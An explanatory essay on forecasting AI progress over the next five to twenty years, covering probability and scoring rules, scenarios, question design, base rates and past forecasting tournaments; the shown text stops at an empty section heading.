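# Forecasting AI five to twenty years ahead and reasoning about unlikely, high-impact outcomes

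## What a forecast of AI in the 2030s and 2040s can and cannot be

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when AI will reach particular levels of ability and what will follow. Strictly speaking, a forecast is the probability that something will happen by a stated date. Much of the field concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, though nearly every forecaster defines it a little differently. A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the dates when such a milestone might arrive. Five to twenty years ahead means roughly 2031 to 2046. Many forecasters think some of the possible outcomes in that period, such as a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity, are improbable, but how much attention these outcomes deserve depends on more than their probability.

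By late 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents: given a goal, they write and run code, use other software and check the results, with little human help. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do, tracks them by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI completes at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of the developer Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes on software tasks in May, at 80% success. The best figure less than three weeks earlier had been an hour and a half. AI also speeds up the making of AI. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5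 Timelines Update*, report. (METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.)

Informed people draw very different conclusions from all this. Lifland and colleagues, most of them at a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI there means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The disagreement is large, though smaller than the 23 years between the figures suggests, because the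 two milestones differ and the panel answered half a year earlier.

### What a probability means, and how to score it

A 20% probability that AGI arrives by 2035 is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects the event given what they know. It cannot be a frequency, like the share of coin tosses that land heads, because AGI, on any one definition, arrives once or not at all. Someone who holds this probability should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by 2035. Two people can hold different probabilities without either having made an arithmetic mistake, because they have different evidence or weigh it differently.

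It takes many forecasts to judge how good someone's degrees of belief are. A forecaster is well calibrated if about a fifth of the things she called 20% likely happened, about half of the things she called 50% likely happened, and so on. A single event shows very little, because something she called 20% likely can happen even if her estimate was right.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose that half of a hundred yes-or-no questions turn out yes. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't show which questions are more likely to turn out yes. A second forecaster says 80% on fifty of the questions, of which forty turn out yes, and 20% on the other fifty, of which ten do. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are more useful because they separate the likely outcomes from the unlikely ones.

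The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, reflects both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. Of the two forecasters above, the first averages 0.25 and the second 0.16.

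The reason for squaring is that it rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *f*, the score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on the number she states, and it is smallest when *f* = *p*. Raising that number to sound alarming, or lowering it to sound sober, worsens her expected score.

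The same formula barely penalises large relative errors about improbable catastrophes. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, she is too low by a factor of ten, which could easily change what a government ought to do. Yet on average her score is worse than that of a forecaster who says 1% by only (0.009)², or about 0.00008. It would take nearly 2,000 independent questions of the same kind for that gap to reach two standard errors. There are not that many independent questions about the end of civilisation, so a good Brier score on ordinary questions is at best indirect evidence that someone's very small probabilities can be trusted.

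### One timeline, several dates

An AGI timeline offers several reasonable answers to the usual question of what year AGI will arrive, and those answers can be far apart. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) works through the timeline that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project held in early 2026 (he has since moved it earlier) for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the date by which arrival was as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

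The distribution is lopsided because an event that has not happened yet cannot happen before today, but it could happen decades from now or never. The probability is therefore concentrated near the present, with a long tail over later decades. Ord divides the same timeline by American presidential terms, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. The next term is the most probable, but a planner who prepared only for that one would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" understates what such a distribution tells us, but is still a better summary than "four years", which almost everyone takes to mean three to five.

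Some news reports have already misled readers by confusing the mode of a forecast with its median. *AI 2027*, the story of superhuman AI that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, took its date from his mode, the year he thought most likely. His median was 2028 at the time and had moved to December 2030 by January 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with newer medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, but comparing 2027 with December 2030 makes the change look like three and a half and wrongly suggests that he had confidently predicted 2027.

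### Forecasts, scenarios and what people do with them

*AI 2027* is a scenario, meaning a connected account of one way events could go, and it need not carry a probability. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even if the writer picked the most likely turn at every point, the story will probably not happen as told. *Introducing AI 2027*, which co-author Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten when the scenario came out, explains that the team kept the year partly because changing it would be annoying. It suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that things go more slowly in about four futures out of five.

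Forecasts and scenarios have three uses: predicting, preparing and persuading. A fair amount of the disagreement about AI comes from judging one use by the standard of another. The aim of predicting is to be right about what will happen, and the test is how well the prediction scores against the outcome.

People can prepare for an outcome without first agreeing on its probability, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends the same approach to AGI, which means choosing futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with, and planning for those. Avin (2024) makes a similar argument from the humanities in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*. He holds that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but that exploring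 possible futures widens the range people consider and gives them a common language for arguing about it. This seems right, but planners with limited budgets still need probabilities to decide which plausible futures to fund preparations for.

Some scenarios are meant to persuade. The AI Futures Project calls its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, as the project argues they should. Forecasts can also influence people when the forecaster doesn't intend them to. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that chip makers planned around, which helped make it come true. A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a disaster and a government responds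 by preventing it, her score suffers because the disaster didn't happen. She can address this with a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if some other event happens, such as 30% if nobody acts and 5% if the government does. But only one of those conditions will come true, so nobody will be able to score the forecast for the other.

### Why five to twenty years is an awkward distance

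A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who makes ten-year forecasts, and waits for each batch to come due before making the next, gets four rounds of feedback in a forty-year career. Making more forecasts at once adds limited feedback because their outcomes are linked. If AI progress stalls in 2030, most of a hundred forecasts about AI in 2036 will go wrong together.

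In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasting exercises that looked ten or more years ahead to see how accurate such forecasts tend to be, but found it difficult to learn much of value. The forecasts were often too vague to judge, and the forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence. In most cases there was also no simple baseline for comparison, so even a correct forecast might have been an easy one.

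*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders, and accuracy fell faster on the topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. This is evidence that some long-range judgement is better than others. But the researchers deliberately chose things that seldom change, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and AI changes quickly.

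AGI has not arrived on the definitions most forecasters use, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody can check whether forecasts of it are calibrated, and skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over. The track record that does exist for AI forecasts is recent and brief. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow. The slowest forecasts came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitics. This result is a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AI forecasts are always hype, but a much weaker reason to believe any particular claim about 2040, since 18 months is a small fraction of the time until then and covers a single burst of progress.

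Many decisions already depend on guesses about the 2030s and 2040s, and refusing to forecast would leave those guesses unexamined. A power station that a utility approves in 2027 may not run until the 2030s, and its owners will need customers for decades after that. A law may take three years to pass and then stay in force for thirty. A student who chooses a long professional training is guessing what that profession will look like in 2040, whether or not she realizes it.

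Not every decision needs a precise probability. Ord considers whether to write a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to having much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. (He means AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that is doubling the pace of science and technology.) The risk of finishing too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by about a fifth. If he had put the chance at 10% or 30%, the reduction would have changed to match, but a book well worth writing would probably have stayed worth writing. Other decisions are far more sensitive to the estimate, especially those where a small probability multiplies an enormous loss.

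Forecasters start by choosing a question that events can settle. They then look at the record of similar cases, extrapolate trends, consult experts and write scenarios. The next steps are harder. They have to reason about rare catastrophes, work out what present evidence shows about things that have never happened, and consider who has to prove what before anyone acts. Someone then has to make a decision, track how accurate the forecasts were and revise them.

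## Turning a claim about the future into a question that can be settled

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a *State of AI Report* every autumn with predictions for the next twelve months, and the last prediction in the 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". He scores his predictions fairly strictly a year later. When a prediction has several conditions, he grades it on all of them, and he gave himself two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the previous year's ten. But he doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear what he will grade this prediction against, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

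Forecasters can make a claim about the future testable by fixing the capability, threshold, date, judge and conditions in advance. For example, they could ask, "By the end of 2030, will AI complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success on METR's benchmark?" The capability is writing software, the threshold is eight hours at 80%, and METR is the judge. The conditions, which are the easiest part to forget, cover what the forecaster should assume (that no government bans large AI models, for example) and what happens to the question if METR changes its tasks or stops publishing.

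What forecasters can measure precisely is often not quite what people want to know. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI that the leading AI company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. They had been using METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete, but they say it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. A forecaster could therefore be right about when AI will complete eight-hour tasks and still be badly wrong about when companies can do without engineers. Forecasters usually address this problem by asking several precise questions about one vague claim.

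### Capability, deployment and social change

Claims about AI are most often ambiguous about what must happen for them to count as true. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. The first is capability, when some AI system can do the task, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people widely use products with that capability. The third is social change, when the effects become measurable in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

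AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast economic change. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, even though they seem to disagree, because AGI might take 15 years to have a major effect on jobs.

People disagree about how long the gaps will be. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which shows that people can start using a new AI product almost at once. But in American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, while factories learned to use it well. Fast adoption of AI is therefore weak evidence that economic change will follow quickly. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might shorten the delays by helping with its own deployment,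 which electric motors could not do.

Which stage a question should ask about depends on the decision. A government worried about AI that helps people make biological weapons needs to know when the capability will exist, because a single user could do the damage. A ministry planning for unemployment can watch the labour market and will usually have more time.

### How far the wording moves the date

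The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades, even when the questions concern the same stage of AI development. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast gave the same 50% chance of "full automation of labour", defined as machines being able to do the same for every occupation, by 2116.

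The 69-year gap is very hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines both milestones by feasibility rather than adoption. This makes it less likely that the gap is another case of confused stages, although Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment. More likely, people imagine different things when they hear "task" and "occupation". Perhaps thinking about a whole job reminds them of parts that nobody would think to list.

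Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers to the two questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This probably summarizes what the surveyed researchers believed better than either median does. The framing of a question also affects the answers, though by less. AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, asked some respondents for the probability of an event by a given year and others for the year at which it would reach a given probability. According to Sarma and colleagues, such framing effects can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

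Changes over time are easier to trust than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly identical from one round to the next. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for every task moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for every occupation from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round. The full title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the dates seem to have kept moving earlier.

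### LEAP's definition, clause by clause

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel one of the more careful definitions of AGI in use. Every clause excludes something that another forecaster might call AGI.

| Clause | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The system is commercially available | A system that its developer keeps for internal use, however capable it is |
| It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional | AI that only matches a typical worker (though it need not match the best one) |
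| It does so in every mainly non-physical occupation, in all sectors | AI that is superb at programming and mathematics but poor at, say, managing people. Plumbing doesn't count either way |
| The comparison is with human performance in 2025 | A moving target. If lawyers do better work in 2035 because AI helps them, the bar stays where it was |
| It does so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation | AI that handles only the routine half of a job |
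| Running it costs at most five times the equivalent human labour | AI that can do the work only at enormous expense |

Under the 90% clause, AGI could also exist while a tenth of the tasks in every office job still needed a person, and that tenth might be what keeps the person employed. The cost clause allows a system four times as expensive as a worker, and few employers would make that replacement. The definition requires only that the capability exist and be on sale, so AGI would count even if hardly anyone bought it.

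It also differs from the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, and neither milestone guarantees the other. A company could have such a researcher but not sell it, or the researcher could be bad at other professions. AI could also beat nine in ten professionals everywhere without replacing the best research team in the world.

Nobody is going to test an AI on every task in every office occupation, so the institute made its own panel the judge. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. This makes the question answerable, but forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. Panellists might be slow to agree that AGI exists, or might have different definitions in mind. In a footnote to its summary of the results, the institute describes AGI as AI that beats "top human performance" on the vast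 majority of non-physical work tasks. That version raises the required performance from the 90th percentile to the top and drops the cost limit. A panellist who remembered the footnote could therefore vote no while one who remembered the full definition voted yes.

### The dispute over three scenarios

An earlier question that relied on the panel's future opinion led to a public correction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes three scenarios, for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by the end of 2030, which panellists were given. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it matches a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. In the rapid scenario, it writes prizewinning novels, does years of research in days or weeks,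 and develops new cures for cancer. Panellists then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

When the institute announced the results, it wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. Critics found two problems with this.

The first was that panellists had no option below "slow". Anyone who expected AI to stall completely had to choose the slow scenario, so the 28% could at most be read as the chance that this scenario would be the closest of the three, not the chance that it would come true. The main critic also thought it strange to present such capable AI as the minimum. One of the report's authors agreed to add the words "best matching", but defended the short list of scenarios because longer surveys get worse answers, and pointed out that some people thought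 the slow scenario had already arrived. On software, at least, later evidence has weakened the complaint about the minimum. In May 2026 METR measured a three-hour time horizon at 80% success, whereas the slow scenario only requires AI to complete about half of eight-hour jobs.

The more serious problem was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 40% chance that progress will be so dramatic that every panellist picks "rapid", and that otherwise none will. Ben is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that exactly 40% will pick it. Asked what share will pick "rapid", both would sensibly answer 40%. Asked how likely it is that most of the panel will pick it, Ana would say 40% and Ben would say zero. The predicted share and the probability are guaranteed to match only if the panel is sure to be unanimous, and the answers don't show which kind of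 forecaster gave them.

The author at first defended the percentages, arguing that asking people to predict a group's later judgement is an established way to reward accuracy on questions with no objective answer. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem because respondents give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

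### Conditional questions and conditional trees

The assumptions behind a forecast can change it as much as definitions do. The LEAP panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely, so dropping the assumption would move the median date to the late 2050s.

Conditional questions can also show where a disagreement lies. Karger and colleagues asked economists what share of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050 under each of three scenarios for AI progress. The share was 62.6% in 2025. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the median forecast was 59.2% if progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. These economists mostly expected people to keep working even if AI becomes extremely capable, so better evidence about AI's abilities would not alone lead them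 to forecast mass unemployment.

Forecasters want to find events in the next few years that should change their minds about outcomes decades away. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for finding such events. The final outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for the probability of this outcome and then for events, at least 10% likely, that would shift that probability substantially. Each event could branch into later ones, which is why they call the result a tree. The researchers used the interviews to write 75 questions with exact thresholds. One would resolve as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or restrict people's lives in one of several other specified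 ways.

A good question of this kind is about an event that is both informative and reasonably likely. Suppose a forecaster gives the final outcome a 10% chance. Event A has a 20% chance of happening, and would raise her forecast to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. (These have to average out to her present forecast: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.) She should expect the answer to move her forecast by 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. Event B would raise her forecast to 80%, but has only a 1% chance of happening. Its expected effect is about 1.4 points, so she can expect to learn much more by watching for A.

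McCaslin and colleagues used a related measure and had eight superforecasters rate a selection of the new questions against ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.27% for a well-known bet on whether a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test.

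Eight people is a very small sample, and the ratings depend on how they said they would change their minds, which may not be how they will. The experts, who were much more worried than the superforecasters, also preferred somewhat different questions, expecting to learn more from whether developers had managed to give AI the intended aims, while the superforecasters cared more about concrete harm. Still, the result suggests that the questions people most enjoy forecasting are poor guides to what they should watch, and that even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

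### Will AI replace scientists by 2040?

The claim that AI will replace scientists by 2040 could refer to any of the three stages, so it needs at least three questions.

For capability, the question could be whether an AI system will match senior scientists in a blind trial of 100 research projects by the end of 2040. A national science academy would draw the projects at random from recently funded grant applications in biology, chemistry and physics. The AI and the human teams would get the same budget, time and laboratory staff to carry out their instructions. Specialists would then pick the better piece of work without knowing who had done it, and the AI would pass if they preferred its work in at least half the projects. If nobody has held such a trial by the deadline, a panel that the forecasters name in advance would decide by majority whether AI could have passed. The question doesn't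 cover the AI's price or whether anyone uses it. It also doesn't test the ability to choose what to study, which is a large part of a scientist's job, because the people who wrote the grant applications had already made that choice.

To measure deployment, auditors could check whether at least half of a random sample of 1,000 papers from 2040 in the same fields declare that AI chose the hypothesis and designed the study. If most journals don't require such declarations, the question is void. The count would miss undeclared use, and it would give more weight to a system that produced a hundred mediocre papers than to a team that wrote one important paper. It also wouldn't show what had happened to the scientists.

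For social change, the question could be whether the number of people employed as life and physical scientists in the US will fall by at least half between 2025 and 2040, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* has a comparable question about the share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies who have at most a year's experience. Employment figures are hard to dispute, but they don't show why employment changed. The number of scientists could halve because the government cut research budgets. It could also rise while AI did most of the research, because cheaper research led to more of it, and a biologist who spent her days checking an AI's results would still count as a biologist.

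A forecaster could give these questions 70%, 40% and 14% without contradicting herself. Another might agree on the 14% for different reasons, which a conditional question would reveal. Suppose the first forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of passing the trial by 2035, and puts the chance of employment halving at 20% if it does and 5% if it does not. That makes 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%. The second gives AI only a 20% chance of passing by 2035, but puts the chance of employment halving at 50% if it does and 5% if it does not, which also gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. If AI passed the trial in 2033, and they learned nothing else, the first forecaster would go up to 20% and the second to 50%.

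## Starting from base rates and the record of past forecasts

Forecasters often begin with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view. Before considering the details of a case, they find out how often similar cases had a particular outcome. The similar cases are called the reference class, and the frequency is called the base rate.

The choice of reference class can change the base rate a great deal. In 1988 Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters about 21 countries and groups that might declare themselves nuclear powers. Three of them (India, Pakistan and North Korea) did so within 25 years, a base rate of 14%. If the list had included every country in the world, the rate would have been under 2%. For a country with a weapons programme, 14% is the better starting point, but only because somebody had already used judgement to draw up the list.

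### Laplace's rule and what counts as a trial

AGI has never arrived, so there are no successes to count. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that covers this situation, using the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance that the one after it fails too is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. Multiply these fractions for the next *m* trials and nearly everything cancels, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

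*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Most histories of AI research begin with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and 70 years have passed since then without AGI. If each year counts as one trial, the chance of AGI in the next twenty years is 20/(70 + 20 + 1), or 22%.

But far more people work on AI in a year now than did in 1960, so it may make more sense to count research effort instead of years. If the running total of effort doubles every ten years, the next twenty years will add three times as much as the past seventy. If we divide the past effort into 70 equal trials, the next twenty years will add 210 more, and the same rule gives a probability of 210/281, or about 75%.

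Switching from years to months barely changes the estimate (240/1,081 is also 22%). Counting work instead of time raises it to 75%, and we can't tell from the record of failure which measure is right. Work is the better measure if AGI mostly needs more experiments, while time is better if it needs a few ideas that take decades to mature however many people are looking for them.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

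In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson points out that Laplace's rule is far too optimistic at the start. Applied in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, or 99% within ten years if each trial is a month instead of a year. Because the estimate starts so high, it is still too high after decades without AGI.

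Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, the starting date, the kind of trial and how quickly failures lower the estimate. He calls the results semi-informative priors because they use general knowledge of how research projects go but no information about how close AI is to the goal. If the first-trial chance is 1/*N* and failures count as they do in Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule.

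To choose *N*, Davidson looked at reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. In a discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, he added that even among some of the best examples of quick, dramatic progress, milestones took more than 50 years on average, and that his list left out the many projects that failed. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, he got a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020. The same formula gives a 5% chance for the twenty years from 2026.

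Counting inputs to research raises these figures too, though less than under Laplace's rule. Davidson counts percentage increases, so that going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 offers the same chance of success as going from a million to two million. His results for 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
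| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A percentage increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A percentage increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI systems | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's weighted average, which gave some weight to AGI being impossible, was 8%. He thought other plausible choices could give anything from 1% to 18%.

In this framework, the long failure to build AGI matters little. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, then 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. That record alone can't justify a figure well below 5%. Someone defending such a figure would have to argue that people in 1956 should already have expected AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years, or bring in evidence that the framework leaves out.

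A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, an explanation of the method, objected that AI research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the approach useless. Davidson defends the trials as only a convenient way to produce a reasonable spread of dates. He also tried modelling AGI as a sequence of steps, and after a few decades the yearly chances were within a factor of two of his original ones. This answers the objection about trials, but the first-trial probability of 1 in 300 is still a guess, and it affects the result more than any other input.

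The framework also leaves out most of what people now know about AI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI and that AGI hasn't arrived. A forecaster in 2026 has also seen what AI can do. To move from 8% to 50%, she needs evidence that is 11 or 12 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. She may well have such evidence, and starting from 8% lets her work out how strong it has to be.

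### Forecasts that ran for decades

Another way to use the past is to check how accurate long-range forecasts have been. Few of them included probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues scored some that did, though only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. On nuclear proliferation, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters (lower is better). The specialists also beat a formula that always gave the true base rate for each period, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, and it helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead.

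Forecasters tended to raise their probabilities too little for longer periods. A constant risk of 10% every five years adds up to 41% over 25 years, because the chance of avoiding it all five times is 0.9⁵, or 59%. By this standard, most people who gave a risk of 10% or more for the first five years gave too little for the later years. Anyone who extends a five-year AI forecast to twenty years could make the same mistake.

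In 1997 the proliferation specialists also gave an average 11% chance of nuclear war within 25 years, while the other forecasters gave 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if one had broken out by 2007, and the specialists did worse. A good record from a period without catastrophes is therefore weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of one.

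Old technology forecasts are harder to learn from. Muehlhauser's review includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55% between 1975 and 2000, to 6.35 billion. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was close, but extending the existing trend would have done about as well, because 55% in 25 years is 1.8% a year, roughly the growth rate at the time. Other old forecasts are impossible to check because, as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) notes, the information may be private, untrustworthy or missing.

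The evidence on shorter forecasts is much better. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the platforms' users had collectively predicted, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The forecasts looked hours to years ahead, so even a sample this large provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2040.

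### What forecasters in 2022 expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the best test so far of whether people who forecast AI well in the short run also have better views about the long run. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered predictions about threats to humanity from 169 superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI.

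Both groups badly underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had put on what actually happened:

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
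| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How badly this reflects on the superforecasters depends on how far the four outcomes had a common cause. If the outcomes were independent, the forecasts imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If faster progress in language models was certain to produce all four or none, the chance could be as high as 2.3%. The right figure is probably much closer to 2.3%. The forecasts still missed badly, but this was something like one surprise, and people who count it as four will draw too strong a conclusion from it.

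In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well AI would do on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model by that date scored about 50%.

XPT participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress, so they did not always underestimate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

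Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, perhaps enough to beat predicting no change, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

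The institute also checked whether the participants who did best on these questions had different views about the dangers facing humanity by 2100, and found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. The short-run scores therefore can't yet settle arguments about the long-run estimates, though some of those estimates may still be better than others. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

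### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

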